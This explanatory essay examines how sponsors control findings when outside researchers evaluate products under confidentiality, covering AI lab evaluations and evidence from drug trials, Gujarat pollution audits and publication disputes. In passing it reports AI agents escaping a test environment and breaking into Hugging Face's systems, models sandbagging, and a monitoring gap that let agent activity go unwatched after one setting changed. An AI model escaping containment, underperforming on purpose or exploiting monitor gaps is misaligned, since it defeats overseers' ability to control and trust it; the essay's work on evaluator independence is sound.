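# Who controls the findings when outside researchers evaluate a product under confidentiality

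## How a confidential evaluation works and where control enters

A confidential evaluation is a test of a company's product by outside researchers who have agreed in writing to keep some of what they see secret. The sponsor is the company that makes the product and pays for the evaluation, grants access, or both. The evaluator is the outside researcher or organisation that runs the tests or reviews the sponsor's evidence. Their contract usually includes a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which bars the evaluator from revealing information that the sponsor calls confidential. Drug companies have long worked this way with the doctors who run their trials, and researchers have measured how such contracts affect what journals publish. AI companies adopted the practice later. OpenAI, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), dates its use of outside testers to the launch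 of its model GPT-4.

Evaluators of AI models typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR explains in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some measure what a model can do in areas such as hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour such as lying, or examine the company's safety procedures.

Who controls the findings became a public question in AI in September 2026. That summer, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, had investigated an incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei cited the incident and committed Anthropic, the AI company he runs, to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like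 access. Infobae reported in *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) that the evaluators would publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and that the company could remove sensitive information but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later, and by early October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies were bargaining for significant control over what evaluators could publish.

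Sponsors and evaluators want different things from an evaluation. A sponsor wants to find faults before its customers do, and it wants outsiders to vouch for its claims. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, describes one common type of assessment as confirmation, in which outsiders check how the company ran its own tests and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. A bad result that stays private is useful to the sponsor because its engineers can repair the fault. If the same result becomes public, it may reduce sales or lead to a lawsuit. Evaluators want to reach their own conclusions and publish them, but they also have salaries to pay and want to be invited back.

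Buyers, regulators, other scientists and anyone else the product might harm sign no confidentiality agreement and depend on what is released. According to ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on a Canadian government site, readers should be able to judge the quality and limits of an evaluation, and other evaluators should be able to repeat it where feasible. They need the methods and data as well as the verdict to do this, but the methods and data contain much of what a sponsor wants to keep secret.

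### Why the evaluator needs secret material

An evaluator could avoid confidentiality terms by buying the product and testing it independently. That may be enough for a bicycle helmet, but it doesn't work when a test must happen before release to be useful, or when the risk depends on things buyers can't see.

After a preliminary test of OpenAI's model o3, METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance by a model, and that it had only limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, concludes that without access to the model's internal reasoning, METR could not have detected such underperformance. For its later model GPT-5, OpenAI let several outside organisations read the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. It also gave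 testers in cybersecurity and biology a version without the usual safeguards so they could measure the model's underlying ability.

Evaluators with access to a company's internal systems can find faults that nobody testing the finished model from outside would come across. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR staff member spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's own AI agents. The software covered only activity that another program had labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting altered the label, and the agent's activity then went unmonitored. Written records can be just as revealing. A sponsor may report that its monitors catch nearly everything, while evaluators can see from its test logs that it tried only weak attacks.

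### The sponsor's case for confidentiality

The obvious worry for companies is losing trade secrets. A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Evaluators working inside a company may also see things they never asked about, such as a research plan in a staff chat. Reuters reported that the AI companies fear evaluators' staff could take such knowledge to rivals. The fear is reasonable because the field has few qualified people, some of them will change employers, and a court can't undo the disclosure once a competitor has learned a secret.

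Logs may contain customers' private data, which the sponsor has no right to publish. Publishing security details is dangerous because, until someone fixes the flaw, attackers can use a report that explains how to evade a monitor. The evaluator may want to keep these details secret as much as the sponsor does. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, withholds its own material where publication could help someone do harm.

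Outsiders also make mistakes. An evaluator who has known a system for three weeks may misread a log or mistake an abandoned safeguard for the current one, and an engineer at the company could spot the error in minutes. A correction printed a month later will not reach everyone who read the first version. Charnock and colleagues note that sharing internal documents with an evaluator may also allow a court to compel their disclosure, which gives the company a reason to share fewer of them or to write them less frankly.

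The sponsor's best argument for controlling the findings is that control gets evaluators more access. Most AI companies that let evaluators in do so voluntarily, and a company that expects its secrets to be published will show evaluators less or invite none. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a ban on taking copies off site could make a company more relaxed about what evaluators see on site. The public may well learn more from a redacted report by someone who saw everything than from a complete report by someone who saw very little.

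These reasons justify keeping particular items out of print, such as a training method, a customer's name or an unrepaired flaw, and giving the sponsor a chance to correct errors. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of evaluation organisations, accepts redaction to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. None of those grounds covers a finding that is merely embarrassing. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can be the same information a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

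The access argument has no such limit. It would support any term, even a veto, if the sponsor would otherwise refuse to take part. Outsiders can rarely tell whether the sponsor would really refuse. As an evaluator gives up more control in return for access, less of what it learns will reach anyone else.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The sponsor's control begins at selection, when it decides whether to have an evaluation, when to have it, and who will conduct it. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as the developer's choice, saying that developers may engage outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may be more willing to commission one-off evaluations like these when they expect good results. Readers of the resulting report can't tell whether the company decided against other evaluations.

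The parties then negotiate a contract, where the key decision is what counts as confidential. If the definition includes the evaluator's own test results, the evaluator needs permission to publish anything, regardless of any promises of independence elsewhere in the contract. This is also the best time for the evaluator to refuse the terms, because it would not yet lose months of work by walking away.

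The sponsor decides which version of the product the evaluator tests, which records it reads and which employees it may question. When METR and Redwood investigated the model involved in the Hugging Face incident, they could not query it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), AI evaluators generally "depend on company goodwill".

The evaluator should control the testing, but the sponsor may still control the building, the computers and the schedule. OpenAI and the two nonprofits first planned that investigation as a two-day visit. It grew to six days over three visits, and according to Reuters, a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have based their report on less complete transcripts, perhaps without knowing it.

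The evaluator then writes a draft. The sponsor can still have a say at this stage, because some facts come only from conversations with its employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), quotes the terms that Apollo Research, another evaluator, agreed with OpenAI in November 2026. Apollo may publish something an employee told it only if it can establish the fact independently or if OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the gap limits its conclusions.

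After the sponsor reads the draft, its rights determine what it can do next. Suppose a laboratory tests a new smoke alarm and finds that it stayed silent in 6 of 50 fires because a sensor overheated. The draft names the sensor's supplier. If the manufacturer, as sponsor, has an approval right, it can forbid publication, and nobody outside learns about the six failures. With a review right, it can only comment. Its engineers might show that a technician had wired two of the silent alarms wrongly. The laboratory would check, correct the count to 4 of 48, and publish even if the manufacturer disliked the rest. A right to notice is weaker still, because the manufacturer only receives the finished report two days early and can use the time to prepare a press statement. A redaction right lets the manufacturer black out particular words, such as the supplier's name, but the report still includes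 the six failures.

Real contracts mix these powers, and a clause's label doesn't reliably show how much control it gives. If the smoke alarm's maker may redact anything it considers confidential, it can declare the figure "6 of 50" confidential and remove it, which gives it most of the power of an approval right. The permitted grounds for redaction therefore matter more than whether the clause is called a redaction right. SecureBio lets AI developers mark confidential business information in its reports but gives them no authority to hide poor performance. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would "review and approve" outside publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. This is an approval right with two stated purposes, which protect the evaluator only if someone other than OpenAI can judge whether a refusal fits them.

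Publication is the last step, and the sponsor may have a say in when it happens and what form it takes. Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of disclosure: no public information, a bare statement that the evaluation took place, a summary, or a detailed report with evidence. They also discuss an exit clause that would let the sponsor block the findings, though the evaluation's purpose and dates would still become public. A silent exit goes further by letting the sponsor leave without anyone learning that it took part. Even when the findings are published, the sponsor may be the one describing them. AI companies publish a document called a system card with each major model, describing its tests and risks, and OpenAI includes summaries of outside evaluations in its own. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes a separate report or statement alongside the company's so that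 readers do not see its findings out of context.

### Conflicts of interest without misconduct

A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that could bias a judgement, whether or not it does. Bak-Coleman's critical blog post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) gives an invented example. Andy and his sister start an AI company and ask their father to invest. Andy gives his sister his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He worries that he will lose the job and any later evaluations if his report is less than glowing.

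In the story, Andy gives way. He would have had the same conflict if he had written a scathing report, which is why the definition does not depend on the outcome. Readers cannot inspect his motives, and he may not know them well himself. An evaluation involves dozens of close calls that an honest person could settle either way, such as whether to run one more test or whether to call a failure rare or occasional. A small bias in each can change the report even if every sentence in it is true.

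METR and Redwood have described this kind of pressure in their own work. After hearing from OpenAI, they edited their report on the Hugging Face incident for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, but they stood by its findings. They also said, according to Reuters, that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. This was not misconduct, and they deserve credit for disclosing it, but readers still cannot tell which sentences would have been more strongly worded without that concern.

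Promising the evaluator editorial control does little about this pressure, because the evaluator feels it before there is any text for the sponsor to cut. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter ask for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would survive an unflattering report. Neither would stop a sponsor from choosing someone else next time. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the standard the forum's members wrote for their own independence, cannot address that either.

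## Choosing and paying the evaluator

A sponsor's choice of evaluator can affect the report even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose five laboratories test smoke alarms, and two of them tend to call a borderline failure "inconclusive". A manufacturer that hires one of those two will probably get a milder report without asking for it, and the other three may notice which laboratories get hired.

Payment can have the same effect. A fee may depend on the result, or it may be so low that the evaluator has to cut the testing short. Some sponsors pay with free use of the product, or fund the test itself, as OpenAI did with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Others offer the prospect of more contracts, early access to the next product, or a job. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that an assessor may own shares in the company under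 assessment, because some qualified people come from AI companies, where staff usually have to wait before they can sell their stock.

### Funding and results in medical studies

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on whether funding goes with favourable results. For the 2017 update of Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues gathered 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). If 50 of every 100 studies with other funding found that the product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did.

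Poor technique doesn't seem to explain the gap. The reviewers found no difference in how the two groups randomised patients, followed them up or selected outcomes to report, and the sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment). A reader who checked only those points would have rated the sponsored studies at least as highly as the others. A sponsor can also influence a study through the framing of its question, its design and the "spin" in its conclusions, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). For instance, a company might compare its new drug with too low a dose of an old one in an otherwise flawless trial.

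Lundh and colleagues write that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, and Lisa Bero, the senior author, spoke of "definitive evidence" of bias. Both claims are stronger than the design allows, because nobody assigned the funding at random. Companies may prefer to pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to expect will work, which would make sponsored results more favourable even if every researcher were impartial. The reviewers graded the evidence as moderate on efficacy and low on conclusions. On harms they had only four papers, and the interval (0.64 to 2.93) was too wide to establish a difference in either direction.

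In sponsored studies, the written conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate in other studies (0.70 to 0.98, from six papers). This difference is harder to attribute to better drugs, because nobody has a reason to write conclusions that don't match the data when a drug works well.

The review is also an imperfect guide to outside evaluators because it covers both studies that companies ran themselves and studies they only funded. The 1.27 figure therefore doesn't measure how a fee affects an outsider's judgement.

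### The Gujarat experiment

Testing how choosing and paying an evaluator affects the findings requires changing the arrangement at random and checking the reports for accuracy. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did both in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a two-year study conducted with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required industrial plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study's category hired and paid a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and air. Regulators, auditors and plants told the researchers that the results were unreliable. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper audit of a textile plant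 cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking the measurements at all.

The researchers randomly selected 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for a new system, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants and paid the auditor from a central pool. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees covered the work and left a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

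Near the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. For suspended particles in boiler smoke, the auditors hired by the plants reported 93% of readings within the legal limit, while the colleges found only 41% within it. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings, 73%, fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

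False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new system, but some continued. The share of particle readings just under the limit was still 39% for the auditors, compared with 14% for the colleges. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second, which let the researchers compare each firm's reports under the two systems. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system, so the improvement can't be explained by more honest firms joining the scheme. Six months after the last audits, the plants under the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

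Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the effect of random assignment alone is unknown. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had an effect, but this comparison over time is weaker evidence than the randomised one. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could still bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and a reputation for leniency would stay valuable despite repeat readings if plants still chose their auditors. Neither random assignment nor repeat readings would do much if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

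The Gujarat study of pollution audits warns that its results may not apply to other sectors, and AI evaluation differs from pollution auditing. A second team can measure the smoke from a boiler again with the same instruments, but much of an AI evaluation is judgement about what the evidence means, and two honest teams may disagree. Gujarat's plants also had a legal duty to file an audit, and the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity if it didn't. Plants that lost the choice of auditor filed at about the same rate as the rest, 70% against 74% in the first year and 70% against 64% in the second, and neither difference was statistically significant. An AI company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can stop doing so.

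### Who pays AI evaluators

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or by subsidising their use of its models, though some decline. The company wrote in 2025 that no payment depends on the results, but it can still give the next contract to someone else. Evidence from credit ratings suggests that the prospect of future business can influence evaluations. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

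Apollo Research charges for its evaluations but tries to limit the influence that payment could give its clients. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price, because it wants AI evaluation to grow into an industry like more established ones. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it. These rules are sensible, and a fee for a defined piece of work is easier to disclose than an informal relationship, but Apollo's income still depends partly on the companies it reports on.

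METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. It relies on donations from foundations and individuals, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In an earlier appeal for donations, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder wrote that it was open to gifts from these employees if they were not senior decision-makers and the gifts stayed below half of its funding. The stricter rule addresses a conflict of interest, since an employee with shares in a company has a stake in how its evaluations turn out.

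METR does accept what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies charge for use of their models by the token. METR uses the free tokens for general research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes listed free access among the reasons METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

### Whether refusing money is enough

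Refusing fees gives an evaluator some freedom. If OpenAI never invited METR back, METR could still pay its staff, but it would have much less to evaluate. METR lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and it produced 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three, which had no company involvement, covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an early post about the organisation's plans, said that METR's future as an auditor would depend partly on whether AI companies were keen to work with it and gave it the necessary access. At that time METR had only informal pilots with companies and no formal commitments on access.

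None of this proves that METR has softened a report, and it has published findings that companies must have disliked. The best evidence of the pressure to soften findings is still METR and Redwood's account of drafting their Hugging Face report. METR refused company money, but that did not remove the worry that companies might stop inviting evaluators.

In some ways, access gives a company more influence over an evaluator than money does. A foundation can replace a lost fee, but only OpenAI can supply an unreleased OpenAI model. Readers can also roughly judge the importance of a fee if they know the amount, but they would struggle to put a value on early access to a model. Free access for general research can make an evaluator more dependent. Barnes wrote that several companies gave METR ongoing access even when it was not evaluating anything for them, so a dispute over one report could hurt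 unrelated projects. An evaluator could avoid this added dependence by using donations to pay the ordinary price for released models.

Refusing fees has drawbacks too. METR hires people who might otherwise work at AI companies, and Barnes described its recruiting as constrained by fundraising while salaries at those companies were soaring. Donors may also have preferences about the findings. Someone who funds an evaluator because they fear AI may prefer an alarming report to a dull one, and METR's rules on company money don't address that.

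### Comparing the remedies

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and, on its own, probably the weakest. A reader who learns that the sponsor paid has a reason for caution but can't correct the findings, because the Cochrane figures are averages over many studies and don't show how much to discount a single one. Disclosure can also conflict with the evaluator's own secrecy. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts information, including funding and relationships with AI companies, into six levels of confidentiality, of which only the lowest is public. A useful statement would give the fee, the value of any free use, past and promised work for the same sponsor, and whether anyone on the team owns its shares.

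Recusal deals with the conflict of interest when a researcher owns shares in the sponsor or is talking to it about a job. It can't help when the whole organisation wants to be invited back. In a small field, it may also remove the person who knows the system best.

Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators who work with a single AI company to rotate after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in the United Kingdom must. Under Gujarat's old system, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, but false reports were still common, presumably because the plant also chose the replacement. Rotation may still keep evaluators from becoming too close to the company, but each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from scratch.

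An evaluator can negotiate fixed terms without waiting for wider reform. The contract should set a fee that covers the full cost of the work and is due whatever the result. It should also specify the model version, the amount of free use and the dates of access. To reduce the evaluator's fear of losing future work, the sponsor could commit to hiring it for evaluations of the next three major models, with the right to end the arrangement only for stated causes such as a security breach. That fear would return as renewal approached, but the evaluator could write at least the first reports without it.

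With a shared fund, the individual sponsor would no longer choose the assessor or pay it directly. Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, each leading AI company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. But the companies would still control access to their models and supply most of the money. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, should get the fund started. If contributions stayed voluntary, a company that disliked the fund's choice of assessor could refuse to cooperate or stop paying.

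Having a third party assign the evaluator therefore works best when that party can require the sponsor to admit an evaluator the sponsor didn't choose, as Gujarat's regulator could. Where no one has that authority, a sponsor can give up part of its choice by contract. For example, it could let an outside body pick the evaluator from a list of qualified candidates, and agree to have a second team repeat a randomly selected fifth of the tests. The second team would need the same access as the first, and someone other than the sponsor should pay it.

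## Negotiating who may stop publication

An evaluator may sign a contract that gives away its right to publish, even if the sponsor neither chose nor paid the evaluator. The best evidence about such contracts comes from drug trials. Before a trial begins, the investigators (the doctors and scientists who run it) file a written plan, called a protocol, with an ethics committee, and many protocols include the terms for publishing the results.

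### How common the power is

Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, collected the protocols of 894 randomised trials that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Companies supported 647 of the trials, in ways that ranged from supplying a drug to paying for everything. Of those 647 protocols, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication, and 393 of these (86%) gave the company a right to disapprove or at least review what the investigators wanted to publish. Only 39 left the investigators free to publish. The other 24 referred to separate documents that Kasenda's team couldn't see.

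The 86% is a share of only the protocols that mentioned an agreement; the figure for all 647 protocols is 61%. Some of the 191 protocols that did not mention an agreement may also have had a restriction in a contract that the ethics committee never received.

The figure also doesn't show how many companies could have forbidden publication. Kasenda and colleagues first separated rights to disapprove from rights to review, but merged them because so much of the wording was ambiguous. Only a right to disapprove lets a company stop an article, so the evidence doesn't support describing the 393 protocols either as vetoes or as harmless chances to comment. If trained reviewers couldn't reliably tell which power a clause gave, the investigators who signed it may not have known either.

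The researchers found published articles for 240 of the 393 trials with a restriction, and only 45 of those articles reported it. Another 177 didn't mention the agreement, and 18 suggested that the authors had been free to publish. Across all the trials whose terms the researchers could check, 25 articles suggested that the company had imposed no constraints, but the protocols contradicted 18 of them.

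Kasenda and colleagues did not ask the investigators whether companies had used their powers, so the study can't show how many findings the clauses changed or suppressed. Trials with a restriction were published somewhat less often than trials without one (61% against 72%), but only 39 trials had no restriction, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

An older and smaller Danish sample gives a better idea of how many sponsors had the stronger powers. For *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg* (2006), Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues read 44 protocols from 1994–95. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and another 18 had other constraints. The team found similar constraints in 44 protocols from 2004. Gornall's *Industry attack on academics* (2009) reports the researchers' conclusion that the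 sponsor could have prevented publication in half of the trials and raised practical or legal obstacles in most of the others. The researchers used Danish records because they could not get access to British protocols. The blog post *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006) points out that the older sample contained only trials that had led to a publication, so the sample leaves out any trial that a sponsor had suppressed.

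Protocols from a decade later look much the same. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, used freedom of information requests to get the documents of 42 trials that Danish committees approved in late 2012 and early 2013. Of the 32 trials fully sponsored by companies, 29 restricted the investigators' right to publish. The researchers also separated some of the powers that Kasenda and colleagues had merged. The sponsor could review drafts in 30 of the 42 trials and delay publication in 21. Investigators were free to ignore the sponsor's comments in 14 trials but had to comply with them in 13. A duty to comply may be worse for readers than a veto, because somebody may notice that a report is missing, whereas a report that the sponsor has rewritten appears under the investigators' names and looks complete.

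None of the consent forms for the 30 restricted trials told patients about the restriction. People often join trials partly to help others, and a secret result helps very few people. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, so they couldn't publish detailed examples of the clauses they studied.

Outright approval rights are still in use. *Safety and efficacy of intradiscal nucleus pulposus allograft versus sham* (Deer, Nunley and colleagues, June 2026) is the protocol for a trial of a back-pain injection made from donated spinal discs. The trial will enrol up to 446 people at up to 21 American sites. The manufacturer, Vivex Biologics, owns all the data and may publish the findings "in its sole discretion", while investigators may publish nothing without its prior written consent. The company plans to publish within 12 months of the trial's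 end, but the protocol doesn't free the investigators to publish if the company doesn't. Medical journal editors advise authors against such agreements, but the protocol shows that a sponsor can still obtain these terms and print them openly. A single protocol isn't enough to tell how common they are.

There is less evidence from outside medicine. In *Thyroid Storm*, an editorial in the medical journal JAMA, Rennie (1997) cites a study of American university-industry research centres in which 35% of the signed agreements let the sponsor delete information from a publication. The editorial is about a case in which a sponsor stopped a whole article after JAMA had accepted it.

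### Betty Dong and Synthroid

Synthroid was the leading brand of levothyroxine, a hormone for people whose thyroid gland makes too little of it. Its manufacturer, Flint Laboratories, wanted evidence that Synthroid was better than competing brands, and approached Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), whose earlier work had favoured it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997), she received $250,000 to compare Synthroid with three other versions.

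Dong signed the contract in May 1988. Under one clause, the data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. University policy prohibited such terms, but nobody in the administration reviewed the contract before she signed it, and she assumed the clause was routine.

By the end of 1990, Dong's team had found that the four products were bioequivalent, meaning they delivered the hormone to the blood at about the same rate and in the same amount. Dong sent the results to Boots, which had taken over Flint. Boots spent the next four years attacking the study's patient selection, laboratory tests, statistics and ethics. Two university investigations found only minor problems. The team submitted the article to JAMA in April 1994. The journal accepted it in November and planned to print it on 25 January 1995.

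University lawyers had reassured Dong about the clause, telling her that such contracts had never prevented publication. According to the consumer group Public Citizen's 1996 *Letter Urging FDA to Review Safety and Efficacy of Pharmaceuticals*, the university's lawyer had also said that the university would defend her if problems arose. But by the end of 1994, Boots was preparing to sell its drug business, which raised the possible damages, and a new lawyer was handling the matter. The university told the authors that it wouldn't defend them if Boots sued. Dong withdrew the article on 13 January 1995.

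In March, the chemical company BASF bought the business for $1.4 billion and merged it into its subsidiary Knoll. A few months later, company employees published their own analysis of Dong's data without crediting her team. They adjusted for patients' initial hormone levels, a step her team considered inappropriate, and concluded that the products were not therapeutically equivalent. The clause bound only the investigators, so it kept them from publishing the data they had collected but let the company publish the same data with the opposite conclusion.

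Knoll allowed publication only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in April 1996 and the US Food and Drug Administration accused the company that November of misbranding Synthroid. JAMA printed the article in April 1997, more than six years after Boots had received the results. Dong's team estimated that switching to the other products could save $356 million a year. Knoll later agreed to settle lawsuits over the delay. According to the Pink Sheet's *Knoll Synthroid*, consumers were to receive $87 million and insurers and other payers about $46 million. The Pink Sheet's *Knoll Synthroid settlement* reported that a separate agreement with 37 states cost another $41.8 million.

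Knoll apologised for blocking the article but maintained that the study was flawed. Rennie thought most of the company's reasons were specious, but he accepted that individual patients' levels of another hormone had varied between products and that some doctors might care about this. That is a reason to print the criticism beside the study, as JAMA did. Doctors could have weighed both in 1995.

Rennie describes two ways to read the contract. On the narrower reading, Dong had signed away her right to publish, and a court would have held her to it. On the other, the clause conflicted with the purpose of the agreement, because Boots knew it was dealing with a university whose staff had a duty to publish. The university could have asked a judge to settle the point before publication, but the researchers feared a long court battle. Rennie doubted that Boots would have sued, given the bad publicity.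 He may have been right, but Dong and her colleagues would have suffered the consequences if he was wrong. Boots stopped publication without going to court because it had the clause and the researchers had nobody to defend them.

### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, studied deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from patients who need regular transfusions. In 1993, she signed a contract with the Canadian drug company Apotex for a randomised trial. Under the contract, she needed the company's consent to disclose information from the trial until a year after it ended.

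Olivieri published an optimistic article about the drug in 1995. But as her trials continued, she found iron building up in the livers of some patients who had taken the drug as directed. The hospital's ethics board told her to inform the patients. Apotex disagreed with her interpretation, and in May 1996 it ended the Toronto trials and threatened legal action if she disclosed the risk.

She informed her patients anyway and reported the results at a scientific meeting at the end of that year, although Apotex tried to stop the presentation. She still feared a lawsuit when Rennie was preparing his editorial and, on her lawyer's advice, declined to speak to him. She published her findings in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 1998. In 2001, an inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers concluded that the hospital and the university had failed to support her effectively.

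The scientific dispute was not settled as clearly. Other researchers questioned her later finding that the drug might worsen liver scarring, and regulators approved the drug for some patients in Europe in 1999 and in the United States in 2011. But deciding whether to warn patients of a possible danger can't wait until everyone agrees the danger is real. The confidentiality clause had no workable exception for such a warning.

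Apotex also had leverage because it could end the trials. That power is common too. Paludan-Müller and colleagues found that the sponsor could stop the trial for any reason in 23 of their 42 protocols. If a contract protects publication but lets the sponsor cancel the work at will, the evaluator has a right to publish only what it learned before the cancellation.

### Immune Response and James Kahn

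James Kahn of UCSF led a trial of Remune, a treatment that the Californian company Immune Response hoped would strengthen the immune systems of people with HIV. According to Morton's *Company, Researchers Battle Over Data Access*, the trial included 2,527 people at 77 American sites. The company and a UCSF research centre paid for it. In May 1999, an independent safety board ended the trial because the drug had shown no clinical benefit and was unlikely to show any.

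The researchers then complained that the company was withholding part of the trial's data from them. The company wanted the article to report a benefit that it saw in a group of about 250 patients who had undergone extra tests. According to BioCentury's *Immune Response, University of California infectious diseases news*, the researchers instead wrote that Remune and the placebo did not differ significantly in that group, either in the amount of virus in the blood or in immune cell count.

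On 1 September 2000, Immune Response began arbitration to stop publication. The Los Angeles Times' *Immune Response Shares Fall 24%* put the company's claim for damages at $7 million to $10 million. The company relied on the university's confidentiality obligations, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's note *Disputes with Investigators over Publication of Clinical Trial Data* (2001). It also argued that nobody should have published until all the trial's investigators had reviewed and agreed on a manuscript, according to BioCentury's *Immune Response falls on arbitration news*. With dozens of sites involved, requiring everyone's agreement could have delayed the article indefinitely.

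JAMA published the study on 1 November. The company's market value fell by $39.4 million that day, several times the damages it was seeking. Investors had known since May 1999 that the trial had ended without success, so the dispute probably caused much of the fall.

Because Immune Response controlled the data, it could make the article less complete and then criticise it for what was missing. But the researchers had enough data to reach a conclusion, and this time the university supported them. In *University of California, San Francisco responds to inaccurate claims by company* (2000), UCSF joined Kahn in publicly rejecting the company's account. Public Citizen reports that in 1995, after the Synthroid affair, the university had issued guidelines urging its researchers not to sign clauses that required a sponsor's approval to publish. The two UCSF cases differ in other ways, but the Synthroid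 author withdrew an accepted article when the lawyers withdrew their support, while Kahn published despite a claim for millions of dollars.

### Software licences that forbid published tests

An evaluator who buys a product on the open market may still be bound by such terms. Some software licences forbid customers to publish performance tests without the vendor's consent. Programmers call these DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 1983, DeWitt and two colleagues published a comparison of database systems in which Oracle's product did badly. Oracle then banned its customers from publishing such results, and other database companies adopted similar terms.

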